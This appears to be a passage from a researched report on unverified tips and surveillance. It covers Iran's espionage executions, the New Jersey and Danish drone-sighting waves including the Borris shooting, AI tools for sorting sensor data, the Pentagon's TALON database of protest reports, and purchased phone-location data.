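The charges against 40 people arrested in Tehran included sending the locations of security forces to foreign media, according to Hands Off Cain's *At Least 43 Arrested in Various Cities* (2026). A new espionage law makes the death penalty mandatory for passing information or footage to foreign media, and on 29 March the head of the judiciary ordered courts to fast-track cases of alleged collaboration.

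Iran hanged Mojtaba Kian on 24 May, less than 50 days after his arrest. He was the first person arrested during the war to be executed. The authorities accused him of sending a satellite channel eight messages about a defence company whose site was later destroyed in an attack, according to Iran Human Rights' *First Execution From 40-Day War* (2026). On 3 August, Iran executed Omid Behzad and Pourya Safvat for allegedly sending military coordinates to Israel. Safvat allegedly did so during the earlier war of June 2025. Iran Human Rights' *Omid Behzad and Pourya Safvat Executed for Alleged Espionage for Israel* (2026) counts at least 12 executions for espionage since 28 February.

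None of these three cases involved a checkpoint, and no independent information about them is available. Iran Human Rights says state media broadcast coerced confessions by Behzad and Safvat. The convictions are therefore poor evidence that the men sent the information, let alone that it guided a strike.

The government also restricted communications, and internet traffic fell to about 1% of normal during the first month of the war. People could still get online through smuggled Starlink dishes or virtual private networks, but the police arrested people for having or selling the equipment. The restrictions made tips harder to send and probably harder to trust, because fewer witnesses could independently confirm a report, while officials who wanted to plant a false one presumably kept their access.

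The blackout also endangered people who were not involved in the tips. On 13 March a resident of eastern Tehran told The Media Line that the authorities had blocked all virtual private networks and jammed satellite television since the morning. For hours, people there did not know which areas Israel and the United States had warned them to leave.

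## Mass drone sightings in New Jersey and Denmark

In New Jersey in late 2024 and in Denmark in September 2025, many people reported drones, but investigators could not confirm most of the sightings. Unlike in Ukraine, where attacks come every night, the base rate of hostile drones was unknown. There might have been several or none among the many aeroplanes, helicopters and lawful drones.

### From the first reports to 5,000 tips

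On 18 November 2024, New Jersey's system for reporting suspicious activity received several reports of unknown drones near critical infrastructure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) got its first reports the same day from around Morris County, where the army develops weapons at Picatinny Arsenal. Two days later the FBI's Newark office opened an investigation, and the FAA banned drones within two nautical miles of the arsenal. On 22 November a similar ban took effect over Donald Trump's golf club in Bedminster.

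Callers soon swamped 911 lines. On 3 December, at the request of local police, the FBI opened a separate tip line by phone and online. By the time officials briefed reporters in a White House conference call on 14 December, the line had received about 5,000 tips, or roughly 450 a day. Fewer than 100 had produced leads that the FBI thought worth pursuing. If each tip took 15 minutes to assess, one person would have needed 31 working weeks to get through them all.

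Fewer than 2% of the tips therefore became leads, but the tip line's precision may have been lower or higher than that. A lead was only a tip that deserved a closer look, and the reported object could still turn out to be a helicopter. The FBI may also have discarded a few tips about real intruders, since it had to judge most of them quickly.

The agencies sent teams of observers, who worked with radar data and found that every large fixed-wing "drone" in the reports was a crewed aircraft. The Department of Homeland Security lent the state police a radar designed for drones, which cues a camera to identify what it detects. The system had found nothing unusual by the day of the briefing. The Coast Guard and its partners found no evidence that anyone was launching drones from ships offshore.

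The FBI also mapped the sightings and found that they were densest along the approach paths to Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports. This supports the idea that people were reporting airliners, although many people live near those airports and would probably send more reports about anything in the sky. The lack of reports from pilots is stronger evidence. A pilot can easily miss a small drone, but many of the tips described large ones.

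In a joint statement in December 2024, the agencies attributed the sightings to harmless objects, including lawful drones belonging to companies, hobbyists and police forces, as well as aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Edwards summarised the statement for a local radio station in *DHS, FBI, FAA, and DoD issue joint statement*. The statement gives no numbers for either group. Americans have registered more than a million drones, so even a witness who correctly identified a drone had usually seen a lawful one.

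The sightings over military bases remained unexplained. An official from the military's Joint Staff confirmed at the briefing that trained security staff had seen drones over Picatinny and Naval Weapons Station Earle. The staff saw them only by eye, and the military had found neither the operators nor the launch sites. It had no evidence of a foreign link or malicious intent, but the official said several times that "we don't know". The law bars the armed forces from using their usual surveillance methods inside the United States, so they depended on the police to search outside the bases.

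The Trump administration gave a somewhat different explanation. On 28 January 2025 its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the FAA had authorised the drones for research and various other reasons, that many others belonged to hobbyists, and that curiosity had made the situation worse. In December 2024 the FBI had found no evidence of large-scale drone activity and had stressed that people were mistaking aircraft for drones. The FAA had not mentioned any research flights at that time. Leavitt named no operator and released no flight records, so outsiders could not check how many sightings were research flights.

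### Denmark's week of airport closures

On the evening of 22 September 2025, reports of drones closed Copenhagen Airport for four hours and disrupted the journeys of about 20,000 passengers (Rothe, 2025, *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic*). The next day, police confidently described two or three large drones and a skilled pilot who seemed to be showing off (Associated Press, 2025, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*). They called the pilot a "capable operator" (TimesLIVE, 2025, *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say*). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure to date and left open whether Russia was behind it.

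Over the following days, people reported drones at several more airports and at military sites, including Denmark's main fighter base at Skrydstrup. OSW's *Drones over Denmark* (2025), an analysis by a Polish research institute, reports that ten countries helped protect an upcoming European summit in Denmark with several hundred troops and advisers. The Danish government called up reservists and banned civilian drones from 29 September to 3 October. During the ban, a confirmed drone was much more likely to be hostile because law-abiding hobbyists had stopped flying, but people could still mistake aeroplanes and stars for drones.

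OSW argued that the intensity and recurrence of the flights showed that someone had planned them, in line with Russia's other hostile activities. That would be a good argument if each report were independent, but reports also recur when a widely publicised sighting sends people outside to look for another.

When the Copenhagen police met local mayors on 29 September, a senior officer still treated the flights as fact but saw no sign that anyone had meant to cause real harm, according to the minutes (Københavns Politi, 2025). The defence minister was more careful in his speaking notes for 8 October, published as Folketinget's *Talepapir* (2025). He was certain that there had been drones over Denmark, but he distinguished a drone from an "air observation", which could be a small plane or light from a wind turbine blade. He also warned that Denmark would probably never know for certain whether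 a foreign state was responsible.

### Two hundred reports and no normal level

Danish military units also sent in nearly 200 reports between 22 September and 6 October, according to Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a summary of the Defence Command's review of its own performance. The reports varied in quality. One object might have been a glider, but the review concludes that in several cases the objects were drones, based on soldiers' observations and technical information.

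The Defence Command lacked clear information on how many drones normally flew over its bases, both before and during the operation. Without that baseline, nobody could tell whether there were more drones than usual that September or whether soldiers had only started to notice drones that had been flying there all summer.

Reports increased in the same period that the armed forces posted extra soldiers to watch the sky. The review doesn't separate cause from effect, but sightings probably led commanders to post more soldiers, who then saw more lights. At first the armed forces had no consistent method for judging a report's reliability. They also headed each one "drone incident", even if nobody had established that a drone was involved, so anyone who counted the headings would have overestimated the evidence. On 29 September they changed the heading to "report of an air observation", and the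 next day they began using a new validation method.

Some of the military's examples are stronger than others. At one air base, soldiers spent about six hours trying to jam suspected drones and fired a shotgun at one, but no wreckage turned up. In another case, observers used thermal equipment to confirm drones over an air base, then jammed them without visible effect. Jamming has no effect on aeroplanes, birds or drones that fly without a radio link. The crew of a naval vessel reported that four drones had surrounded it, close enough to shoot at. They had also seen the drones with thermal equipment. Stars cannot explain that report, and distant airliners would be a poor explanation.

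### Nine months of police work

In June 2026 the broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts what they had found. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reports that eight had reached a conclusion, and none of them could establish with certainty that there had been illegal drones. The police in south-east Jutland, whose district includes Billund Airport, had examined radar and telephone data, surveillance video and witness statements, but could neither confirm nor rule out illegal drone activity.

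The Copenhagen police reached the same result a day later and closed the case without a suspect, according to *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026). In *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn*, Poulsen (2026) wrote in the headline of a social media post for the newspaper Jyllands-Posten that the police regretted how they had described the drones. The police's early certainty may have affected later reports, because people who have heard that a skilled pilot is flying large drones over Denmark are more likely to think a strange light is one of them.

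The police and military conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because the police were looking for proof of a crime, mostly at civilian sites, while the armed forces judged what soldiers had probably seen over bases. But neither has published enough evidence for outsiders to check its conclusions, and doubts soon arose about one of the military's best-documented cases.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

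In September 2025, a unit was guarding Ukrainian trainees at Borris, an army camp and firing range in western Jutland. *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026) describes sightings on earlier nights, including a drone that reportedly hovered 30 metres above the ground and shone a light on a building. The following night, soldiers fired nine shots at suspected drones and missed. On 28 September, they fired 43 shots at what they believed was another drone.

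According to the Defence Command's June 2026 review, someone at the camp noticed an object at about 8.05 that evening, checked a flight-tracking service and found a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people at several places in the camp saw a different object at 150 to 200 metres. Soldiers watched it for about five minutes and, at about 8.20, shot at it after it had passed over the camp. The Defence Command thought it unlikely that they had shot at a crewed aircraft, because no relevant flight was near Borris at the time.

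This conclusion depended on the time of the shots. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that TV 2 found villagers who had heard gunfire at least 11 minutes before the official time. One of them, Helge Madsen, wrote in a message at 8.09 p.m., "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Flight data put a Widerøe passenger plane directly over the area between 8.06 and 8.07, on its way to Billund.

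On 1 October 2026 the army chief, Major-General Peter Boysen, admitted that the soldiers had fired between 8.06 and 8.08, while the airliner was passing. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the army relied on a soldier's video from 8.06 and the record of a phone call at 8.07 and 57 seconds, which it believed came after the shooting. The army command had arrived at the same times before November 2025, when an official account gave 8.20 instead, and the new account does not explain the change.

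The soldiers insist that they were shooting at drones, in a completely different direction from the plane. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026) quotes the army as still saying that the targets were probably drones. The army also says that the bullets could rise only about 1,900 metres, while the plane was at 2,100 metres and never came within about 2,700 metres of the soldiers.

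If those distances are right, the soldiers could not have hit the plane, but they may still have been aiming at it. The main reason for ruling out a mistake was that the plane had already gone. The corrected times removed that reason, and most of the remaining evidence against a mistake is the soldiers' own testimony. The new times are also hard to reconcile with the June account. If someone first noticed an object at 8.05 and the shooting was over by 8.08, there was not enough time for a check of the flight tracker, a ten-minute gap and five minutes of watching a second object.

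Madsen's message is a good example of a useful tip. He sent it within minutes, long before anyone disputed the time, and the flight data confirmed that a plane had been there. The message is good evidence of when the shooting happened but weaker evidence of the target, because Madsen saw lights pass over and then heard shots, and could have connected the two by mistake.

### Why an airliner can look like a drone

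Someone who sees lights against a dark sky usually cannot tell how far away they are. The Widerøe plane, a Dash 8-400, was about 33 metres long. At 2,700 metres it would look as long as a 1.8-metre drone at 150 metres, because the drone's length and distance are both 18 times smaller. At those distances, an airliner flying at 450 km/h would also seem to cross the sky as fast as the drone flying at 25 km/h. An experienced soldier can misjudge this too, since marksmanship doesn't help in judging the size of an unknown object at an unknown distance.

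In the June account, witnesses recalled that the object filled most or all of a rifle's sight. If the sight had an 8-degree field of view, the airliner and the 1.8-metre drone would each have covered less than a tenth of its width. The object may have been larger or closer than the witnesses thought, or glare may have made its lights look bigger.

In DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025), Mick West, who investigates reports of unidentified objects, says that what looks like a large, stationary drone is often a bright star. An apparent pair of small drones may be distant planes, and drones that seem to fly in formation may be planes or satellites. His examples come from sightings that somebody identified, so they are biased towards stars and airliners, whose positions are on record, and away from small drones that leave no public trace.

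### How publicity multiplies reports

News of a sighting makes more people watch the sky and makes each of them more likely to report an ordinary light as a drone. Suppose 20 times as many people are watching as before, and each is ten times as likely as before to mistake an aeroplane for a drone and report it. False reports then rise 200-fold, even if what is flying hasn't changed. Reports of real drones rise by less, because someone who sees an unmistakable drone beside a runway would probably have reported it anyway. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, therefore falls as the number of reports rises.

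Publicity makes people more likely to report something in the sky as a drone, much as NORAD made its radars more sensitive by changing their filters in 2023. No agency can reverse this effect on the public the way NORAD could change its filters back, and official briefings may prompt even more reports, even when they are meant to reassure.

The number of real drones can also rise. If Leavitt was right about curiosity, some New Jersey residents flew their own drones. The joint statement lists police drones among the objects people reported, and police may have flown some of them to look for the others. A later sighting can therefore be accurate but unrelated to whatever people saw first.

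A large number of witnesses is therefore weak evidence if they all had the same reason to be wrong. If 300 people under a flight path honestly mistake the same airliner for a drone, they agree about the time and direction because the airliner was there, and they may agree that it was a drone because they read the same news. ePPO's identity checks would not help, since nobody is lying. The soldiers at Borris had seen or heard about drones on previous nights, so their reports of the object on 28 September were probably not independent either.

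Witness reports are most useful when they can be compared with something that does not depend on the news. If two people several kilometres apart record the direction of a light at the same moment, an analyst can locate it, as with ePPO's reports, and check whether an airliner was there. Each report needs an exact time and a compass direction, without which a tip such as "saw drones last night" is nearly impossible to check.

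### Sixty incidents in Europe

The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about 60 reported incidents in 11 European countries between August and November 2025. The Moscow Times article *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* summarises the results.

| Finding | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drones | 4 |
| No evidence to verify the sighting or its origin | 40 |
| Another explanation | at least 14 |

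Of the 18 resolved incidents, four (22%) involved Russian drones, three involved hobby or tourist drones, and 11 did not involve drones. It would be wrong to apply the 22% rate to the 40 unresolved incidents, which could include a larger share of small drones. A crashed military drone leaves wreckage and an airliner leaves a flight record, but a small drone that returns to its operator may leave no evidence.

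Russian drones have entered NATO countries. On the night of 9 September 2025, about two weeks before Copenhagen Airport closed, around 20 flew into Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down. *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, May 2026) counted 12 incidents in Latvia, seven in Lithuania and five in Estonia since the start of 2025. On 7 May 2026, several drones crossed from Russian territory, and one came down at an oil depot in the Latvian town of Rēzekne. The political crisis that followed brought down the Latvian government. On 19 May, a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time.

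These cases make it more believable that Russia would send drones over Denmark, but they are quite different from the Danish sightings because the drones crossed a nearby border and often left debris. Some were Ukrainian, and Ukraine blames Russian electronic warfare for diverting them from targets inside Russia. Identifying the maker of a recovered drone therefore does not necessarily show who intended it to be there.

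Denmark's justice minister argued in June 2026 that some questions may never be answered because hybrid warfare, which mixes covert and military means, depends on an adversary who stays hidden. This is true, but a lack of evidence matters more when a real drone would probably have left some. Suppose a reported object had a 50% chance of being a drone before the investigation. Finding no usable evidence lowers that chance to 44% if only 20% of real drones leave such evidence, and to 9% if 90% do.

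Denmark was probably closer to the first case, because its armed forces lacked equipment to measure an object's distance and to record it by radar, video or sound. New Jersey had specialised sensors in place by December, so the lack of detections there means more, at least for the places and nights the sensors covered.

A lack of proof also matters more across many reports than in a single one. If 20 drone incidents were real and each had an independent 20% chance of leaving evidence, the chance that none did would be about 1%. Any single Danish report could still be correct, but a large wave of drones is hard to believe unless one careful operator used the same methods each time.

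Governments had to act long before they knew any of this. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem*, a policy brief on air incursions, warns that media attention increases the pressure to act on a faulty assessment, and that officials may mistake civilian drones for hostile ones. Closing an airport for four hours is expensive but reversible, whereas a rifle bullet fired into the air can kill someone up to five miles away when it falls, according to experts quoted by sUAS News.

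### SitaWare: a shared picture for Denmark

On 8 October 2026, a week after Boysen's admission, Denmark's defence procurement agency announced a contract with Systematic, whose AI architect had given a talk on patterns of life at sea. B.T.'s *Kunstig intelligens skal hjælpe Forsvaret med at opdage dronetrusler* (2026) reports that Systematic's SitaWare software will use AI to search large amounts of information for patterns, deviations and possible threats. The armed forces will install it at several military sites and connect it to their existing counter-drone systems. Police and other authorities should be able to see the same information. The agency did not announce a price or a starting date.

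The contract complements an August purchase from the Danish company Terma, whose system combines data from different sensors into one view of drone activity. In its June review, the Defence Command planned to use microphones, radio-frequency sensors and cameras, among other sensors. As B.T. describes them, neither announcement mentions reports from the public.

Such a system could have logged the shooting at Borris alongside the airliner's position, so the armed forces would not have had to reconstruct the time from a video and a phone call. It might not have stopped the soldiers from firing. Someone had already looked up the airliner, but it was hard to tell whether the object in the rifle sights was that plane. A nearby sensor that measured distance could have resolved this in seconds, with or without AI.

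For the rest of the Danish sightings, the system would have helped mainly by recording normal activity. With a year of data, analysts could tell whether ten detections in one night were unusual for a particular base. In September 2025 no such record existed, and there were few sensors to create one. Software trained only on soldiers' reports from that month would have learned how often soldiers reported lights after a week of alarming news, rather than what activity was normal.

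A simpler program could remove many false reports by comparing the time, place and direction of each sighting with the positions that aircraft broadcast and the known positions of bright stars and satellites. People would then examine the remaining reports. Military aircraft don't always broadcast their positions, so an unmatched sighting wouldn't prove there was a drone.

### Base Operations: comparing one base with another

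The US Air Force is paying for software that does more of the analysis across bases. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 4 December that the service had expanded a contract with the start-up Base Operations by up to $2 million, through early 2028. The prototype combines detections from the government's counter-drone systems with open-source data. It shows activity around a base's perimeter and uses AI to look for similar flights, including at distant bases. It then recommends whether to investigate a flight or set it aside, with reasons.

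The software would replace a slow reporting process. Cory Siskind, the company's chief executive, described staff who typed each sighting into a spreadsheet and made a new slide from it every day to brief their commander. In one arrangement, they sent their data to an agency and waited two months for a presentation that was already out of date. Commanders want to know whether a drone operator is "careless, clueless, or criminal".

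That question would have been hard to answer in New Jersey. The confirmed sightings at Picatinny and Earle were all visual, so the program would have had no sensor tracks to compare. If guards at both bases had recorded their sightings in the same format, the program might have shown whether the flights had similar times and routes. The public's tips would have been less useful because thousands of people were reporting airliners on the same few approach paths. A program that looks for repetition and similarity could wrongly flag those reports as a coordinated operation unless it first removed the known aircraft.

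The program also needs past flights already known to be criminal or innocent to learn which flights are criminal. But the military never found the operators in New Jersey, and the Danish police found no suspects. Siskind is also selling the program he describes, and neither the company nor the Air Force has published a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

According to Siskind, the head of US Northern Command has said that drones intrude on military installations once or twice a day, but could not say whether intrusions are increasing or more systems are detecting them. Comparing bases won't settle the question unless the software also records how many sensors each base had and which nights they were on.

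## TALON: a US military database of suspicious-activity tips

From 2003 to 2007, the US military used a system called TALON (Threat and Local Observation Notice) to collect reports of suspicious activity that might threaten bases or personnel. Unlike most of New Jersey's drone tips, which were about lights in the sky, many TALON reports were about people, and some stayed on file after analysts had judged them harmless. The armed forces had a similar scandal during the Vietnam War.

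### The Army's files on protesters

In 1965 the Army began gathering information on civilians in case it had to send soldiers to deal with riots. Its intelligence units were supposed to start only when a deployment to a particular city looked likely, but according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*, nothing in the plan stopped them from starting earlier. By the end of the decade, more than 1,500 plainclothes agents were working from 300 offices, according to Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain who exposed the programme in January 1970. History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past* repeats his figure.

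The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, estimated in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that the Army had opened files on 100,000 Americans and about as many organisations, from the right-wing John Birch Society to the civil rights group NAACP. Army agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren because they thought a local "dissident" might be there. In North Dakota, they infiltrated a student fraternity that was reportedly planning to "tear up" the town and found that it was planning a large beer party.

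According to a 1972 Senate Judiciary Committee report, all this was of "no practical value" to commanders who had to deal with disorder. Most of the files were about peaceful people.

The Army first answered questions from Congress with a long, reassuring letter. Baskir (1974), who was chief counsel to Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee, recalls in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* that the letter satisfied most of the legislators who had written, but not Ervin. In February 1970 the Army ordered the databases at its intelligence headquarters destroyed, and in June it restricted the monitoring. Ervin's bills to ban such surveillance failed, and in 1972 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over it by five votes to four.

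The main surviving limits were therefore the Pentagon's own rules. A 1980 directive prohibited gathering information on Americans outside the military solely because they opposed government policy. It also required the armed forces to destroy information about such people within 90 days, unless a law or an approved exception allowed them to keep it.

### From a suspicious incident to a shared database

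The Air Force designed the TALON report in 2001 for Eagle Eye, a neighbourhood watch programme around its bases. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007), the form was for reporting anomalies, meaning "observations that are suspicious against the steady state context". People rather than software detected these anomalies, and each observer had to decide what was normal.

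In May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, extended TALON to the whole department. Civilians, service members and police officers could all report an incident. Many civilians simply told someone they knew in the military. A military security, police or intelligence unit then wrote the TALON report. Wolfowitz's memo listed seven kinds of incident:

- non-specific threats
- suspected surveillance of bases or personnel
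- suspicious questioning
- tests of security
- unusual repetitive activity
- bomb threats
- anything else that someone reasonably believed was related to terrorism against the military

According to *The Pentagon's Counterspies* (Richelson, 2007), each entry in the database gave the date, place and type of incident, a summary, whether the case was still open and how credible the threat seemed. If an analyst had discounted the report, the entry gave the reason. Reports could also include names, physical descriptions, addresses, phone numbers and number plates.

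TALON reports went first to local commanders and then to the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA), a Pentagon agency founded in 2002. CIFA stored them in a database called Cornerstone and shared them with military terrorism analysts. A second network gave more than 1,900 users at over 400 installations and organisations near-real-time access to reports. CIFA received more than 5,000 TALON reports in the first year.

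From March 2004, CIFA also awarded at least $33 million in contracts for automated ways to search documents, commercial data and internet traffic for terrorists and spies. One project was meant to document "normal and abnormal activities" to find threats from insiders. Richelson has no doubt that CIFA also used the TALON database for data mining, but gives no example.

### Protests in a terrorism database

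On 13 December 2005, NBC News revealed a 400-page extract from the database, which listed 1,519 incidents over about ten months. About two dozen of them (1.6%) appeared to concern real threats, and about four dozen concerned anti-war meetings or protests.

The 1.6% figure alone is not strong evidence against TALON, since fewer than 2% of tips to the FBI's 2024 drone line became leads. The protest entries were worse because they recorded lawful political activity, and analysts sometimes left them in the database even after recognising this.

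One entry listed a meeting at a Quaker hall in Lake Worth, Florida, as a "threat". A small group had met there to plan a protest against military recruiting in schools. Another entry concerned a protest at an air show in Fort Lauderdale. An analyst decided the protest was not a credible threat and noted that it involved a "US group exercising constitutional rights", but the entry stayed in the database.

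The ACLU's *No Real Threat* (2007), based on documents the civil liberties group obtained through a lawsuit, gives more examples. A report on the War Resisters League quoted its rules against violence, property damage and weapons, then warned that members might favour vandalism. Another report covered Veterans for Peace, which had put up white crosses at a university with permission. It described the group as peaceful but added that future protests "could become violent", a warning that peaceful behaviour could not disprove.

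Several of the tips in the ACLU's examples came from federal security officers who had received the groups' own email alerts. Others came from the police or an Army officer, and few came from worried neighbours. The officers were largely forwarding announcements that the organisers had written to attract a crowd.

The reports could still affect the people in them. After a tip from the Pentagon, police cars followed about 200 people on a peace march in Akron, Ohio, in March 2005. Richelson, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Army analysts intercepted emails, took information from activists' websites and compared the results with police databases.

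The Inspector General, by contrast, concluded that the Pentagon had used no intelligence methods, open or covert, to obtain the information in TALON reports. He based this on the sources named in the reports, but those sources might not show what analysts did after receiving a report.

### What the reviews counted

The Inspector General examined the first 1,131 reports that CIFA deleted after the press began asking questions.

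| | Reports |
|---|---|
| In the database in December 2005 | about 13,000 |
| Deleted from 2 December 2005 to 18 January 2006 | 1,131 |
| Protest reports among the 1,131, by CIFA's count | 186 |
| Protest reports among the 1,131, by the Inspector General's count | 263 |
| Deleted by April 2007 | 5,231 |
| Kept for more than 90 days without the required review | no count |

In April 2006, the Pentagon's internal review found that as many as 260 entries, or no more than 2%, should not have been added or should have been removed, according to Fox News' *Secret Pentagon Database Collected Wrong Information*. But the Inspector General found that CIFA had not destroyed any TALON reports before December 2005, so the missed reviews affected far more than the protest entries.

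According to a Pentagon memo obtained by the ACLU, about 2,821 reports contained information about "U.S. persons", mainly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations. If these arrived at a steady rate from May 2003, about 2,500 were more than 90 days old by December 2005. The number overdue could be several times 260, though it is probably below 2,500, since some reports may have qualified for an exception and CIFA's definition of such information was broad enough to include a witness's name or the make of a car.

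Later deletions also suggest that the 2% figure was too narrow. By April 2007, CIFA had deleted the equivalent of 40% of the original 13,000 reports because the incidents had been resolved, had no apparent link to terrorism or were protests.

The Inspector General nevertheless defended the protest reports, concluding that commanders needed such warnings. Of the 263 reports, 157 described events that had taken place, and 75 of those involved arrests, court appearances, violence, damage or police intervention.

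This argument is weaker than it looks. CIFA found its 186 reports by searching for the words "protest" and "demonstration", while the Inspector General read every report and also counted vandalism, theft and violence against recruiters or their offices. Many of the 75 may therefore have been ordinary crimes that involved no demonstration. Police intervention also doesn't show that the protesters were violent.

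His best example is a protest against recruiters at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in April 2005. About 300 people took part, a staff member was slightly hurt and someone slashed the tyres of recruiters' cars. The report was accurate and the advance warning was useful, but recruiters could have received that warning without the Pentagon keeping a file on the organisers afterwards.

### Easy to file and hard to delete

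TALON made it much easier to add a report than to remove one. Officers could expect blame if they failed to report something before an attack, but faced almost no consequences for a needless report. A weekly vigil outside a recruiting office might seem to fit the category "unusual repetitive activity". A Pentagon official later told the Senate that some staff had come to treat TALON as a way to tell commanders about demonstrations.

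CIFA originally built Cornerstone to track foreign visitors to military sites. The software could not identify reports about Americans or flag those due for a 90-day review. Analysts could not edit or delete reports, and only CIFA's computer staff could remove them. An analyst could therefore write that the Fort Lauderdale protest was harmless but could not delete the report about it.

TALON received about 420 reports a month on average. If CIFA had removed reports that no one validated within 90 days, the database would have held about 1,260 unvalidated reports at a time instead of about 13,000.

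Wide sharing made mistakes harder to correct. Officials had instructions to classify reports at the lowest possible level so that more people could read them. Deleting an entry from Cornerstone would not have removed it from the notes of a police department that had already received a warning.

Old reports also made new ones look more serious. Two reports about weekly pickets in Atlanta cited the Santa Cruz protest to warn recruiters about a group involved. Army analysts reviewed photographs and records to see whether the same people were organising different protests. Committed activists go to many protests, so a search like this will find connections even if nobody is planning anything illegal.

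Deleting every copy of a report, however, can prevent auditors from checking whether the rules were followed. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, erased all the TALON reports from its own network in November 2005 without keeping an archive, so the Inspector General could not determine whether it had followed the 90-day rule. He could examine the protest entries only because CIFA had saved its deleted reports on discs, under the control of its general counsel. A sensible compromise is to remove expired reports from the system that analysts search but keep a sealed copy for auditors for a limited time.

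### The defence of unverified reports

Officials argued that critics had misunderstood the system's purpose. In a statement, the Department of Defense (2005) said TALON was where it first stored "dots" of information that it might later connect before an attack. Another official compared it to a neighbourhood watch. Gordon England, Wolfowitz's successor, wrote in March 2006 that TALON had detected international terrorists' interest in specific bases and led to investigations, though he named no cases.

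This is a good defence of collecting unverified reports, but not of keeping them all. One person photographing a gate means little, but the same car outside three bases might matter, and nobody could notice the pattern if each base discarded its report. The same Pentagon statement said that staff had to remove unvalidated reports in less than 90 days, but CIFA had made its first deletions only that month.

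Ninety days may also be too short for some reports, since terrorists can watch a target for longer than that. In October 2006 England asked CIFA to use its data to assess whether the rule needed changing. A longer limit would be easier to justify for reports of suspected surveillance of a base than for reports of a protest that had already taken place.

England had by then restricted TALON to reports of possible international terrorism. New reports fell from an average of 49 a month to seven. The actual drop was larger, because the 49 excluded reports that CIFA had since deleted. CIFA also began checking reports before adding them and had rejected 607 by April 2007.

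That month James Clapper, the Pentagon's new intelligence chief, recommended closing TALON, and it shut down on 17 September 2007. A spokesman said it closed because its analytical value had declined, not because of public criticism. But the Inspector General reported that Clapper's office had also cited the programme's image in Congress and the media.

### eGuardian and the rules that replaced TALON

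The Pentagon first sent new reports to the FBI's Guardian system. In May 2010 it adopted eGuardian, an unclassified FBI system that police forces also use. Federal News Network's *DOD Implements Suspicious Activity Reporting System* (2010) says the decision followed a six-month trial and a recommendation from the review of the shootings at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas.

Only law enforcement personnel and analysts have access to eGuardian, according to a 2012 article in the Army bulletin Military Police. One of them must therefore enter any tip that a member of the public gives to a base. Reports with a possible link to terrorism pass to Guardian, where the FBI assigns them to one of its joint terrorism task forces. The people who guard a base are therefore not the ones who decide whether to investigate someone.

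Military units may run their own tip lines, but a Department of Defense instruction calls eGuardian the "exclusive unclassified means" of reporting suspicious activity, so a tip that a unit decides to report should end up there. This could prevent another database like Cornerstone. However, eGuardian shares some reports with federal, state and tribal agencies, so a mistaken report may be shared more widely than it would have been under TALON.

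The Pentagon's current instruction dates from December 2019. According to GlobalSpec's summary, it puts the Army in charge of the military's use of eGuardian, creates a working group to oversee that use and applies Part 23 of Title 28 of the federal regulations where relevant. Part 23 allows police intelligence systems to keep information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion of criminal conduct, and requires a review at least every five years.

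The meeting at the Quaker hall would clearly fail the test of reasonable suspicion. Many useful tips would fail it too, because someone who photographs a gate may have done nothing wrong. Whether the test applies to a raw tip therefore depends on whether officials treat the tip as criminal intelligence or as something that comes before it. Five years is about 20 times TALON's 90-day limit.

Another Department of Defense (2013) instruction, last changed in 2020, prohibits gathering criminal intelligence on people who have no connection to the military and pose no reasonably expected threat to it. The Code of Federal Regulations is looser in one respect, since it lets Army police collect information to protect installations from "potential threat". The Church Committee criticised similar wording in 1976, finding that investigating people for their "potential" for violence had inevitably led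 to surveillance of lawful political groups. The TALON report on Veterans for Peace used the same reasoning.

It is unclear whether AI now sorts eGuardian reports. Software could find duplicates, flag reports due for review and put urgent ones first. It could also repeat TALON's mistakes. A program trained on what officers had reported as threats would have learned to treat anti-war meetings as threats. Analysts' later decisions about which reports were credible would be better training data, though they would reveal little about threats that nobody reported.

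## Purchased data and the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with AI companies

TALON collected reports that people chose to write. The US military also buys records of people nobody has reported, including where their phones have been and which websites they have visited. Officials call this commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy from companies.

Most of these records are uninteresting on their own, and there are far too many for analysts to read. Language models can read them, and a dispute over that use was reportedly one reason the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in February 2026.

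### From a phone to a military buyer

A prayer app needs the user's location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca. If the developer has added a data broker's code to the app, the phone also sends the broker its location, the time and an advertising identifier. The identifier is a string of characters that distinguishes the phone from others without naming its owner. The broker pays the developer, combines the records with those from other apps and sells them, sometimes to a defence contractor that resells them.

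Advertising auctions are another source. When an app has space for an advert, an exchange sends details of the phone, which may include its location, to many potential bidders. Even those who don't win receive the details, and some companies have collected and resold them.

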